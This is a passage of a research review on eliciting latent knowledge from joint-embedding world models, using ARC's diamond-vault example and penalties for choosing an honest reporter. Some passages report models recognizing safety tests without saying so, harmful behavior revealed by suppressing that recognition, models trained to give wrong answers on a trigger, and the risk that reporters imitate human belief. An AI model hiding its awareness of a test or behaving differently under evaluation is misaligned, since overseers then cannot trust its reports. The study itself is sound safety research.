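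Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded World Model*, use no language labels to train their world model. They take two frozen parts from a model built to find videos that match a text. The encoder turns a video clip into an embedding, and the readout maps both clips and sentences into a shared space, where a clip lies close to a sentence that describes it. Li and colleagues train only a predictor between the two. It receives the current frame, together with rendered pictures of the robot's planned positions, and forecasts the embedding of the clip that the camera will record. Its loss is the squared distance to the embedding of the real clip. The planner then chooses the actions with the lowest cost:

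cost = −cos(readout(forecast), readout(instruction, current frame))

This joint-embedding world model takes its goal as a sentence instead of a picture. In a simulated test with 288 new tasks, a robot had to work out which of four cubes an instruction meant and where to put it. Planning with the model solved 87% of the tasks. Ten models that output robot actions directly, fine-tuned on the same demonstrations, averaged 22%. The planner chose among twelve motions it had seen in training, so the test measures whether it can recognize the outcome that fits the sentence and provides little evidence about new movements.

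Much of this success comes from the borrowed readout. When Li and colleagues replaced the forecasts with embeddings of the real future clips, the planner solved 93% of the tasks. When a smaller model from the same family supplied the encoder and readout, the planner solved only 33%, even with the real clips.

The readout scores how well a sentence describes what the camera will show. ARC's human simulator also works from the predicted footage, so the readout in Grounded World Model is close to a human simulator by design. A diamond and a perfect picture of one produce the same clip, so the readout must give them the same score. Because the readout stays frozen, training on labels cannot turn it into a translator. Unlike a goal picture, a sentence can mention the camera. If the owner's instruction says to leave the lens uncovered, the readout might give a lower score to a plan whose predicted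 clip shows the screen going up.

*VL-JEPA* (Chen, Shukor and colleagues, 2026) attaches language to an encoder that learned without it. Its layout resembles a joint-embedding model with a reporter, although it doesn't predict the effects of actions. A frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder turns a video into embeddings. A second network takes these and a question, and outputs an embedding of the answer. This network does the reporter's job, though Chen and colleagues call it the predictor. It starts as the last eight layers of a small Llama language model. Training pulls its output toward a text encoder's embedding of the correct answer and pushes it away from the embeddings of other texts in the batch. A decoder turns the output into words when someone needs to read it.

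The training texts are captions, generated video descriptions and, in a later stage, 25 million question-and-answer examples. On four tests of visual question answering, VL-JEPA performed about as well as established vision-language models such as InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL. A reporter can evidently answer in English even when the encoder was trained without language. But this reporter gets human judgment from Llama and the text encoder, then learns more of it from the captions. As ARC's appendix anticipated, the reporter can acquire a model of people even if the encoder doesn't contain one.

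Scoring answers by their embeddings also risks treating answers with different meanings as similar. Chen and colleagues give the example of someone flipping a light switch. "The lamp is turned off" and "room will go dark" are both good answers, so the text encoder should place them close together. It might also place "the diamond is safe" close to "the camera shows a diamond". If no training clip reveals the difference, the loss does little to separate them.

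The table shows what each system's training would favor if it included a theft behind a perfect screen.

| System | Source of human judgment | What training scores the output against | Favored output after the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety filter trained from scratch | Labels only, if people supply them | Labels from people or sensors | Whatever the labeler recorded |
| Semantic World Models | Pretrained vision-language model | The simulator's true state | "Gone" |
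| Grounded World Model | Frozen video-language model | Embedding of the real future clip | Embedding of a clip that shows a diamond |
| VL-JEPA | Llama layers, text encoder and captions | Embedding of a text about the video | Embedding of the annotator's description |

Pretraining on language can help the translator too. A reporter that already has the concepts "diamond", "screen" and "fake" only needs to connect them to the latent state, rather than learn them from the vault's labels. Language models are the best source of evidence on which reporter benefits more.

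### When the question and the training data are both text

A language model predicts how a text will continue, instead of predicting footage, and a person draws conclusions from reading the text. Developers then usually train the model further on ratings of its answers, and raters can reward only what they can check. Because questions and answers are also text, a model that has learned to continue human writing can already answer as people with many different beliefs would, without this further training.

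Training on language may also have produced something like a translator. Whether a statement is true often affects what people write next, so a feature that tracks truth could help a language model predict text. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues looked for such a feature without using labels, by turning each question into a pair of contradictory statements and training a probe to give opposite, confident verdicts on them. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites this work among the evidence that models often contain relevant knowledge before they express it reliably. However, a probe that found a particular person's opinions about the two statements would pass the same test, because those opinions would also be opposite and confident.

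In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes on the middle layers could often still recover the correct answer, which is good evidence that a model can represent the truth while outputting something else. But the researchers knew all the correct answers, whereas the hard cases in ARC's problem depend on facts that no labeler knows.

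*God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a 2026 survey, describes how researchers learned to break activations into large dictionaries of features. When they first used these dictionaries for practical jobs such as lie detection, the results were generally no better than those of simpler methods.

Another 2023 experiment compared imitation with knowledge more directly by training strong language models on labels from weaker ones. A perfect imitator would have copied all of the weaker models' mistakes. According to Harris and colleagues, the strong models avoided some of these mistakes and reproduced others. Further training on unlabeled text related to the task helped the strong models recover the correct answers. This suggests that a reporter is more likely to ignore labeling errors when the concept behind the labels is already prominent in the model.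 Errors that follow a simple pattern, such as a rater's preference for agreement, are harder to remove.

Harris and colleagues try to use a model's understanding of its judges. They tell the model during training how reliable the feedback is, then ask it to answer for a better judge than any it has encountered. In one experiment, a model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. The prompt stated how suggestible the judge was, and the reward for approving a wrong answer rose with the judge's suggestibility. All the judges in training were at least somewhat suggestible. When the prompt later described a judge who was not suggestible at all, the model approved 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without these descriptions. The 21.6% is an average over nine training runs, six of which learned to use the descriptions.

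The vault's owner could do something similar by marking some labels as coming from a viewer and others from the operator, then asking for the answer of a judge who misses nothing. A reporter without language could receive a number for label quality, but it could learn what the number means only from the labels. Even a reporter with language might answer as a very careful person would, rather than as such a judge, and would then miss a trick that no person could discover.

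### Turning activations into text

Newer methods read a language model's internal activity more directly. One of them is the Jacobian lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced in 2026. A language model passes a vector *h* from layer to layer, and at the end a fixed matrix W turns this vector into a score for every token, a word or piece of a word, in the vocabulary. The lens estimates how a small change to *h* at layer ℓ affects the final vectors at that point in the text and later:

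J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

The average covers many positions in a thousand texts. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ, rescaling the result, and then multiplying by W gives a ranked list of tokens that the activation generally makes the model more likely to produce, whether or not they appear in its current answer.

The lists contain conclusions that the models had not written down. In safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" showed that a model had recognized the test, and suppressing the corresponding activity could bring out hidden harmful behavior. The lists for a model trained to write malicious code included "secretly" and "trick". But the basic lens finds only concepts that fit into a single token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, made the lens more reliable by fitting a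 separate J to each cluster of similar activations and giving little weight to clusters that produced poor readings.

A second method produces whole paragraphs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two networks, both starting as copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation *h* into text, and the second tries to reconstruct *h* from that text alone. Training reduces the squared distance between *h* and its reconstruction. After training, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

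Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that researchers could train earlier systems that answer questions about activations only on questions whose answers the researchers already knew. ARC's labels have the same problem. An autoencoder avoids it because its text is scored against the latent state instead of a person's opinion.

However, a low reconstruction error doesn't mean that the text is true. The two networks could also agree on a private code. To keep the text readable, the team first trains them on summaries written by another language model and then penalizes the first network for drifting too far from ordinary language. The resulting texts still contain false details. For example, the explanation of a passage about a dynasty may name a king of that dynasty whom the passage never mentions. Getting the theme right is often enough for an auditor looking for leads, but not for the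 vault's owner, because "an attempted diamond theft" describes both a failed robbery and a successful one.

Nobody can observe a model's real beliefs, so the team could not compare the explanations with them. Instead, they checked whether the explanations changed when they should. Signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test appeared more often in test transcripts than in ordinary use, and became rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the explanations showed this suspicion more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations, while in most of them it hardly ever appeared in the model's written reasoning. In another experiment, AI agents investigated why a deliberately misaligned model behaved badly. Agents with the explanations did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed without seeing the data that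 had caused the problem.

Single neurons can also suggest what to investigate. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) why Anthropic had moved its interpretability work toward uses of this kind. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people learn less from reading what they write. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but the team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

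These results show that researchers can extract useful information from a language model beyond what its answers contain. Most of this information is about the model's own situation and plans, such as whether it represents its current task as a possible test or which rhyme it is about to use. Researchers can compare this information with the transcript, the training data or the model's later behavior. Extracting a fact about the outside world that nobody can check, such as where the diamond is, remains harder.

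An autoencoder for a joint-embedding model would also be harder to start training, because no copy of LeWorldModel can write. Developers would have to use a separate language model and first train it on descriptions that people or other models wrote from the footage. Reconstruction would then reward the language model for mentioning anything else in the latent state, possibly including a hidden theft. But an odd choice of adjective could encode the theft just as well as the word "stolen".

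### Is a vocabulary an anchor?

The Jacobian lens works because the matrix W links directions in a language model's final layer to words. A joint-embedding model has no such matrix, which might suggest that nothing links its embeddings to concepts people recognize.

For the individual numbers in an embedding, this is correct. Take LeWorldModel and rotate every embedding in the same way, replacing *z* with R*z*. Adjust the predictor so that it undoes the rotation, makes its forecast and rotates the result. The prediction error stays the same, because rotation preserves distances:

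‖Rẑ − Rz‖² = ‖ẑ − z‖²

SIGReg's expected penalty doesn't change either, because it draws its directions uniformly at random. If the networks can absorb the rotation, the original and rotated versions have the same expected loss, so the seventeenth number may mean different things in two equally good models. A language model's final vectors could also be rotated if W were rotated with them, but each row of W would still correspond to a known word.

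People can easily replace the missing anchor when they have labels. Rotating the representation doesn't affect what a linear probe can read from it, and probes recover positions from LeWorldModel very accurately. VL-JEPA connects a whole vocabulary to an encoder that had none. But these connections come from labels and captions, which are unreliable in the cases that matter to the vault's owner.

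Some evidence also suggests that networks can be interpretable without a vocabulary. *I Can See Everything* discusses a 2026 study in which Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, examined both image and language models and concluded that most of their neurons have an understandable role. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of the neuron responses had one main job. *I Can See Everything* describes this as important but cautions against comparing it with a much lower earlier figure, because the two measure different things. The result may not carry over to joint-embedding models, because many image models learn to sort pictures into named classes, which gives them a small vocabulary.

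A joint-embedding model's encoder assigns an embedding to every recorded frame, so an owner can interpret a forecast by looking up the frame with the nearest embedding. This works, but it interprets the embedding only in terms of what the camera shows. After a theft behind the screen, the lookup would return a picture of the diamond on its pedestal. Words have a similar limit in a language model, since the lens finds what the model is disposed to say, which may be false.

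The lens's averaging could still be useful with pictures. Suppose one activation inside the predictor tracks the missing diamond, and the predictor uses the same activation whether the screen is up or down. Changing this activation has no effect on the forecast while the screen is up. But averaged over many recordings, the effect of changing it would be to push forecasts toward an empty pedestal, and the nearest frames would show the owner what the activation stands for. This would need no words or labels, but it would work only if some of the screens in training came down again.

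## How complicated is the translation from embeddings to human concepts?

A reporter that imitates people has to contain a model of how people reason, while a direct translator only has to find the concepts that people ask about. This suggests training the reporter to be as simple as possible. Christiano and colleagues considered this and rejected it because, for some predictors, the translator would be more complicated than the imitator. Their worked example is a grid of cells with no language, so it is a fair test of whether the argument applies to joint-embedding models.

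### Preferring the simpler reporter

Training normally lowers the reporter's error on the labeled cases. A complexity penalty adds a second term:

error on the labels + λ · size of the reporter

ARC's pseudocode measures size by the sum of the squared weights and sets λ to 0.1, but Christiano and colleagues expect essentially any measure of complexity to fail in the same way. If two reporters fit the labels equally well, training should produce the one with the lower penalty. The owner could also train a reporter for a single question, such as whether the diamond is in the room. The translator then only has to locate one concept, while the human simulator still needs the whole human model, because people use what they know about thieves and cameras to answer even that question.

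The counterexample is a very large predictor. Building a bigger predictor doesn't make the human simulator larger, because the simulator's size depends on the human model. But the translator grows as the predictor's concepts get further from people's. Suppose the question is how many people are in a room. The translation is short if the predictor represents solid bodies. If it represents molecules, the translator needs a way to recognize a body among them, and each further step down, to atoms and then to fields, may add more rules. Eventually the translator could be longer than the entire human model. Christiano and colleagues admit that this example isn't very realistic and that the steps can't continue forever, since the physical world has finite complexity.

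An ontology mismatch is a difference between a model's concepts and people's. In the standard example, the model uses the concepts of physics, which are finer than everyday ones, though ARC doubts that a real mismatch would look like that. A model could also use broader concepts than people do. For instance, it might forecast politics from laws about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes. ARC worries most about mismatches too messy to describe as either finer or broader.

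LeWorldModel's embedding has only 192 numbers, which is too few to describe every atom in a room. It seems more likely that the numbers mix human concepts together, such as a single number that combines the position of a robot arm with the angle of a block.

### Gliders and cell counts

ARC's Game of Life world, where observers see only counts of live cells, makes the comparison between the two reporters precise. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step. The predictor has learned these rules.

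The observers have used the counts to work out seven kinds of object and some rules about them. One kind has size 4 and stays still. Another has size 5, moves diagonally, and emerges on 2% of steps from regions the observers call "active". This is the glider, a well-known pattern of five live cells.

To answer a question about gliders, the direct translator needs a table that gives the pattern of cells for each object. The human simulator needs the observers' rules for how objects move, collide and decay. ARC assumes that everything else is simple, including counting cells and checking whether a pattern is at a given location, so comparing the complexity of the two translators means comparing the table with the rules.

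For real gliders the table is tiny, since nine yes-or-no values describe a three-by-three square. If the objects were much larger, each entry in the table would grow in proportion to the number of cells, but the observers' rules would hardly grow, because a larger object only needs a larger number under "size". If the observers' whole model takes 40,000 bits, a translator that handles a single object becomes longer than the simulator once the object fills a square more than 200 cells wide.

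This assumes that nothing shorter than a full list of cells describes the object. Many large patterns in the Game of Life consist of repeated parts or grow from a small seed, and a short program can generate those, so a bigger predictor need not make the translation longer in practice. The penalty still fails as a worst-case solution, because ARC needs only one plausible case in which the translator is longer.

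The example involves no language, but it depends on the predictor in two ways. The grid model represents far more detail than the observers perceive, whereas joint-embedding training tends to discard detail. The human simulator also gets its observations easily, by counting cells. With a joint-embedding model, the simulator must first work out from the embedding what the camera would show. A less familiar embedding could therefore make both reporters longer. The human simulator probably keeps some advantage, because the encoder computes embeddings from pictures, so appearance should be among the easiest things to read from them.

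### Training that recovers the world's variables

There is also a mathematical reason to hope that joint-embedding training keeps the translation short. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) studies LeJEPA, a simpler relative of LeWorldModel without actions or a predictor. LeJEPA pulls together the embeddings of two related views of a scene, such as two nearby video frames, while SIGReg keeps the embeddings as a whole spread out in a bell curve.

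Let *s* be a list of the N variables that describe the scene, such as positions and colors. A fixed process g, such as a camera, turns *s* into a picture, and the encoder turns the picture into an embedding:

*z* = enc(g(*s*))

Linear identifiability means that training to the lowest possible loss always makes the embedding a linear function of the true variables. For LeJEPA, Klindt and colleagues prove that

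*z* = Q*s*

where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. A weighted sum is enough to undo this. If the owner wants to know one of the true variables, the direct translator is therefore a linear probe with N weights, however intricately the camera mixes the variables together.

The theorem holds only for a well-behaved world. The variables must be independent of one another and have the same distribution in both views. Each must change by a rule of its own, plus random noise that does not depend on its value. The main result also requires every variable to follow a bell curve, with the second view given by

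*s′* = ρ*s* + √(1 − ρ²) · η

where η is fresh bell-curve noise and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the two views. The embedding must contain exactly N numbers.

An example with a single variable *s* shows why the best encoder is linear. Suppose the values of *s* in the two views have a correlation of ρ = 0.9. A number in the embedding that equals *s* has the same correlation, but one that equals a quadratic function such as *s*² − 1 has a correlation of only ρ², or 0.81. If 80% of a number's variance comes from a linear term and 20% from a quadratic term, its correlation is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.882. Because the embeddings have a fixed variance, bringing the embeddings of the two views closer together is equivalent to raising this correlation, so any nonlinearity in the encoder increases the loss.

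Klindt and colleagues also prove that, among worlds of this kind, only the bell curve gives this guarantee. For other distributions, the function of a variable that changes most slowly still preserves the order of its values, but it may stretch parts of the scale. For that function to be a straight line, a*s* + b, the variable's probability density p must satisfy

K · (log p)′(*s*) = −c(*s* + b/a)

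where K is the strength of the noise and c is a positive constant. The right-hand side is a straight line, so log p is a parabola and p is a bell curve. A yes-or-no fact, such as whether the diamond is present, doesn't fit the theorem's assumptions at all.

In simulations that met the assumptions, linear probes recovered up to 2,048 variables with an R² above 0.999. The team then used images of a simulated two-joint arm. When they drew the joint angles from bell curves, R² reached 0.95. When they used recordings of an agent moving the arm toward goals, the best setting overall used frames eight steps apart and gave R² values of 0.80 and 0.78 for the two angles. With successive frames, the values were 0.71 and −0.03, so one of the angles could not be recovered. When the true angles were used to predict the embedding instead, they never explained more than half of its variation. Klindt and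 colleagues recommend collecting data by something close to a random walk, which would be an undesirable way to operate a vault.

They also tested embeddings with too few numbers. In a world with eight variables, a smaller encoder kept some variables nearly intact and lost the rest, instead of blurring all eight. Nobody knows in general which ones it will keep. A real building has far more than 192 variables, which is a reason to expect an embedding to miss some facts completely.

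The theorem has a version for imperfect training, in which the error shrinks steadily as the loss approaches its minimum. But an embedding can omit a whole variable and still have a loss very close to the minimum. With 192 variables and ρ = 0.99, the lowest possible value of the term that pulls views together is 2(1 − ρ) × 192 = 3.84. Replacing one variable with a quadratic function of another adds 2ρ(1 − ρ) = 0.0198, an increase of about half a percent. SIGReg would also penalize the replacement, because the square of a normally distributed variable has a lopsided distribution, but a developer who watched only the prediction error could easily miss it.

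The theorem connects the embedding to the variables of the world, but ARC's problem also includes getting from those variables to the concepts people use. Suppose an encoder perfectly recovered every cell in the Game of Life, up to a rotation. A weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates would then give the state of any cell. The translator would still need a table listing which cells make up a glider.

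### Two states, one picture

Klindt and colleagues list no assumptions about the camera. They state the theorem for any function from the true variables to the embedding. But a real encoder receives only the picture, so it can produce *z* = Q*s* only if different states always give different pictures. All four picture-making processes in their two-variable tests meet this condition.

In *I Act Therefore I Am*, Liu, Huang and Shi (2026) give a theorem for models with actions that explicitly assumes the observation process is invertible. They explain that without this assumption, exact recovery is impossible in general because distinct states may look the same. *SplitJEPA* (2026) makes a similar assumption.

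In the toy vault, the camera shows the same picture whether the diamond is safe or has been stolen behind a screen. In *Frozen in a Frame*, Zhang and colleagues define a variable as identifiable from an observation if some function of the observation always gives its value. The diamond's presence is therefore not identifiable from the final frame, and a bigger network or more recordings would not change this. *Task-Aware Identifiability* (2026) makes the same point with a simplified camera that produces the same image for corridors of different depths.

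The theorems could still help with tricks that leave a trace in the picture too subtle for people to notice. Suppose the screen darkens one corner of the picture too slightly for any viewer to detect. The pictures then differ, so the condition on the camera holds, but a human simulator would still report that the diamond is safe. If training recovered the variable behind that darkening, a linear probe could read it.

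If the translation misses a fact, the owner should therefore first check whether the recordings contain it. *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (2026) used a simulator of deformable objects in which drawing the scene as pixels could hide an action that had a physical effect. Even the data that went into the encoder wasn't enough to identify the objects' stiffness reliably.

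When the camera condition holds, Liu and colleagues get a stronger result than recovery up to a rotation, because each number in the embedding corresponds to one true variable, possibly on a stretched scale. This requires 2d + 1 actions that alter the variables' behavior in sufficiently different ways, where d is the number of variables, so ten variables need 21 actions. *DSReg* (2026) also distinguishes recovering individual variables from recovering them up to a rotation. With good labels, a probe can undo a rotation, so the difference matters mainly to an owner without them, who could study the embedding one number at a time if the individual variables were recovered.

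### Probing and steering video models

Large video models are not trained under the theorem's conditions, so whether simple probes work on them has to be tested. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on every layer of three sizes of the V-JEPA 2 encoder and of VideoMAE-v2, which learns by reconstructing missing pixels. The probes were trained to tell physically possible videos from impossible ones, such as clips in which an object vanishes.

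In all three V-JEPA 2 encoders, accuracy rose from about 50% (chance) to between 85% and 95% roughly a third of the way through the network, peaked in the middle layers, and fell toward the output. A reporter that reads only the final embedding may therefore miss information that was easier to read in earlier layers. In ARC's counterexample, the translation gets more complicated as the predictor grows, but there was no sign of that across these three model sizes, at least for this judgment.

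The team also made videos of a rolling ball with known motion. Probes could decode the ball's speed and acceleration from the earliest layers, but could decode its direction of motion reliably only from about a third of the way through the network. To see how widely the network spread the information about direction of motion, they trained a probe, removed the direction in activation space that it used, and trained another on what was left. They could repeat this 40 to 50 times before the ball's direction of motion could no longer be decoded.

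Changing the represented motion was harder than reading it. When the researchers shifted the activations along one probe's direction, the decoded motion was still more than 80° from the target on average, compared with 90° for random guessing. When they shifted the activations along all the probes' directions together, the error fell below half a degree. They measured both errors with probes, so these results don't show that the model would forecast a different path for the ball.

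In a separate experiment, Joseph and colleagues blocked attention between nearby patches of the video in the layers where direction became readable. The R² for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14 and accuracy on impossible videos fell from 78.3% to 61.7%, while accuracy at classifying still images barely changed. Detecting direction and detecting impossibility therefore depend on some of the same processing. But the probes for the two used almost unrelated parts of the activations. The average angle between them was 69°, where 90° would mean no overlap.

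In ARC's simplest picture of translation, the predictor keeps a list of what is at each point in space, and the reporter looks up the diamond in that list. The results for V-JEPA 2 suggest that the network instead computes separate answers to separate questions. Each answer may be easy to read with a probe, but that probe may not help with the next question, and every new probe needs its own labels.

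*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) reports much easier steering in VideoMAE-base, a smaller pixel-reconstruction model. Adding a single vector to the activations moved the average probability of "impossible" to 1 or 0. However, this vector came from the same probe that measured the result. Adding enough of a probe's own weights to its input will always move its output, so the experiment provides little evidence about what the model predicts will happen. The probe was also right only 70% of the time before any steering.

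In *A weekend trying to teleport objects in Yann LeCun's world model*, the blogger orikabeli changed the activations of LeWorldModel's encoder on PushT, a block-pushing task, and checked the effect with small networks trained to read positions. Adding a suitable vector moved the arm across the scene, but no method moved the block without moving the arm almost as much, probably because the block never moves by itself in the training recordings. The small networks could still read both positions accurately, so a quantity can be readable without being separately editable. The test used only ten starting frames, but the same problem could arise in the vault, where the diamond and its picture nearly always appear and disappear together.

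### Translating without labels

If separately trained models arrive at nearly the same latent space, a translator built for one might work on another. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Social-JEPA*, trained pairs of joint-embedding models on different views of the same things, with no contact between the models. They then took embeddings of the same state from both models and fitted a matrix W so that

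*z*₂ ≈ W*z*₁

On new pairs, the fit had an R² of 0.891 for photographs of toys taken from angles 160° apart, 0.852 for a car's front and rear cameras, and 0.838 for its front and side cameras. A probe with weights *a* on the first model becomes a probe with weights (W⁻¹)ᵀ*a* on the second, without further training.

This similarity doesn't seem to come specifically from predicting embeddings. On the toy photographs, a model that reconstructs pixels reached 0.882, and MoCo v3, which learns by contrasting images, reached 0.987. With all the pixels scrambled, the score was still 0.616. For models trained on the ImageNet photographs, *Social-JEPA* reports two very different figures, 0.873 and 0.489. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026) also proves a theoretical limit. In a related kind of training, pairs of views of the same state determine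 at most which set of features the encoder learns, and leave the axes free to rotate.

A map with a high average R² could also lose the information about whether the diamond is missing. These embeddings have 384 numbers, so at an R² of 0.891, the unexplained variance is equal to that of about 42 average numbers. W also maps one model's embeddings to another's, not to human concepts. If the first model's reporter is a human simulator, W will transfer it just as well as it would transfer a translator.

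Another approach is to look for something like words in the latent space itself. In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) replaced each embedding from a frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder with the nearest of eight symbols, which were learned from the embeddings alone, without labels. Liu then compared how often each symbol appeared in contrasting categories of human action, chosen as stand-ins for differences in grip, object shape and timing.

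The frequencies differed by more than chance would explain, but a symbol carried only 0.036 to 0.117 bits of information about the category. Telling two equally common categories apart perfectly takes 1 bit. Liu interprets this to mean that V-JEPA 2 represents different actions as gradual variations on a shared core. Eight symbols may also be too few to capture the differences. Liu points out that a symbol has no meaning of its own, so people must find out what it stands for by checking which conditions produce it. For the vault, that check would again require trustworthy labels.

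### From position to "stolen"

Positions and speeds are favorable cases for a probe because a simulator supplies the correct value for every frame and can move an object to many places while the rest of the scene stays the same. The camera usually shows the position directly, and a few successive frames show the speed. When Joseph and colleagues tested for impossible events, the video also showed the moment when the event happened.

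Whether the diamond has been stolen depends on permission as well as location. A burglar could take it out of the building by the same route as someone the owner sends to have it cleaned. A camera may show who carried it, but not whether they had permission. ARC's narrow version of the problem avoids much of this difficulty by asking only whether the diamond is in the room. That is a question about position, and a linear probe may well be enough to answer it when the diamond is in view.

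A model that kept track of the diamond behind a screen might store its position in an equally readable form. In PokeWorld, for example, linear probes could partly recover an invisible property once the model had to predict touch. The complexity of the translation therefore seems a smaller problem for today's joint-embedding models than for ARC's predictor. The more serious problems are that the latent state may not contain the fact, and that the labels may not distinguish the fact from appearance.

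A complexity penalty doesn't solve either problem, and when both reporters are short it can favor the wrong one. Suppose one number inside the predictor is 1 when the camera shows a diamond and 0 when it shows an empty pedestal. Another is 0.1 when the diamond is really there and 0 when it is gone. In ordinary labeled cases, either number is enough to give the right answer, which is 1 for "present" and 0 for "gone". The human simulator gives the first number a weight of 1, and the direct translator gives the second a weight of 10. ARC's penalty is the sum of the squared weights, so it is 1 for the simulator and 100 for the translator.

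The reporter that fits these labels with the smallest sum of squared weights mixes the two numbers, with weights of about 0.99 on appearance and 0.099 on the truth. After a theft behind a perfect screen it outputs 0.99, so it is almost certain that the diamond is safe. SIGReg would even out such differences in scale between the numbers of an embedding, but it doesn't act on the predictor's internal activations, where a single-frame model would have to keep track of a hidden diamond. The owner could rescale the two numbers to the same size before training the reporter. The weights would then be 0.5 each, and the reporter would output 0.5 for the same theft.

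## Do other penalties on the reporter single out the translator?

Besides size, Christiano and colleagues considered penalizing the reporter for the time it takes, for reading the predictor's results late, for working with many different predictors, and for giving inconsistent answers. Each penalty replaces the size term in the reporter's loss, and each has a counterexample. In a joint-embedding model, some of the counterexamples look less realistic, but two of the penalties can't be computed as ARC wrote them.

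### Charging for computation time

To answer even one question, a human simulator has to do inference in the whole human model. The predictor has already done its own inference, so the direct translator may be able to look up the result. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest penalizing slow reporters.

Looking things up can take a lot of computation. If the predictor's Bayes net has 10¹³ nodes, almost any question may involve many of them. In ARC's Game of Life world, the translator has to check every cell of a pattern, so its work grows in proportion to the pattern's size. ARC assumes that the observers' counts get coarser as objects get larger, so the imitator's work grows more slowly.

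The translator would keep its advantage if human inference were hard enough. The owner needs cases that the predictor has already used a lot of computation to solve and that an imitator would have to solve again. Decrypting a message without the key wouldn't qualify, because the predictor can't do it either, so neither reporter could answer. But suppose a thief sets a complicated mechanism in motion, and the later footage depends on where the mechanism stops but doesn't show it. The predictor has to simulate the mechanism anyway, and the translator can use the result. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out a clever dataset of this kind, and they found this counterexample more hopeful than the earlier ones.

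For a joint-embedding model, the costs of answering one question are:

Direct translator: R

Human simulator: D + H

R is the time needed to read the fact from the latent state, D is the time needed to work out what the camera would show, and H is the time needed for human inference. In ARC's vault, D is close to zero because the predictor outputs the video. D is larger here because the predictor outputs an embedding, which isn't a picture. If the predictor grows but the embedding doesn't, D stays the same while R may keep rising. Having to work out what the camera would show therefore makes the imitator slower, but doesn't guarantee that it is slower than the translator.

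D can also be tiny. An imitator can tell whether the diamond is in view from a weighted sum of LeWorldModel's 192 numbers, without producing a picture. R may be just as small. Klindt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training recovers the world's variables up to a rotation. Each variable is then also a single weighted sum. If a fake screen slightly darkens a corner of the picture, a probe for the screen and a probe for the visible diamond would each take 192 multiplications under those conditions, so the time penalty can't distinguish them. The penalty favors the translator only on questions where a person would have to reason about what the picture means.

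### Reading the predictor's work early

A predictor computes its video last. It should compute facts about the diamond earlier, or "upstream", so a reporter that depends on the video is suspect. Christiano and colleagues propose letting the reporter choose which activations to read and penalizing it for all the computation that produced them. They also penalize the reporter's own computation, since otherwise it could read only the inputs and redo the rest of the predictor's computation without penalty.

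In their example, a robber puts up a fake screen and steals the diamond, and much later the screen rips on camera. Suppose the theft comes in the second step of the forecast and the rip in the fifth. The translator can answer "gone" and incur a penalty for only two steps. The human simulator incurs a penalty for all five, because a viewer's answer depends on whether the screen rips.

The robber who rigs the camera and then steals only if undetected defeats this penalty. If the rigging takes place in the first step, it is certain after that step what people will believe, but not yet what will happen to the diamond. Now consider a reporter that answers "safe" as soon as it can show either that the diamond will be safe or that people will believe it is. If T_truth and T_belief are the steps at which those two questions are settled, it stops after

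min(T_truth, T_belief)

steps, which is never later than an honest reporter would stop. The shortcut gives the right answer in ordinary recordings, where nothing is wrong if nobody will notice anything wrong. If it saves more computation in training than it costs to look for, training will prefer it. In the rigged vault it will answer "safe" after one step.

This bad reporter still contains something close to a translator, because it also looks for the true answer. Christiano and colleagues think it is plausible, but less likely than not, that improved penalties would make a typical bad reporter work this way. People with AI assistance might then learn the shortcuts separately and remove them.

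ARC's pseudocode uses randomness to measure how late a result comes in the model's computation. Its autoencoder samples a latent state by drawing random numbers ε and transforming them. The reporter receives ε, the earlier footage and the actions, and has to recompute anything else it uses, so later results take more computation. LeWorldModel's predictor returns one vector and draws no random numbers, so the reporter would have no ε and would have to repeat the entire forecast from the first frames.

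A developer could instead attach a reporter to every layer of the predictor, as Christiano and colleagues also suggest, and prefer the earliest one that works. The reporters would have to be trained on forecasts rather than on the embeddings of recorded outcomes. The embedding of a recorded outcome is computed from the final picture, so the earliest thing a reporter could read is the picture itself, and the penalty would favor the same information that a human simulator uses.

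Even on forecasts, there may be no upstream computation of the truth for the reporter to find. Liu and colleagues point out that a model can predict accurately without recovering the causes of what it observes. In the toy vault with a screen that never comes down, the predictor may never compute whether a theft takes place. T_truth is then infinite, and the reporter can only stop at T_belief.

### Counting the predictors that a reporter fits

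A translator is like a dictionary for one particular predictor. To find out whether there is a diamond in the room, it might compare the 38th node with the 187th, which would give gibberish on a predictor that arranged its nodes differently. A human simulator needs only the video, so it works with any predictor that represents video in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a penalty for the number of predictors that a reporter works with:

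size of the reporter in bits + log₂(number of predictors it works with)

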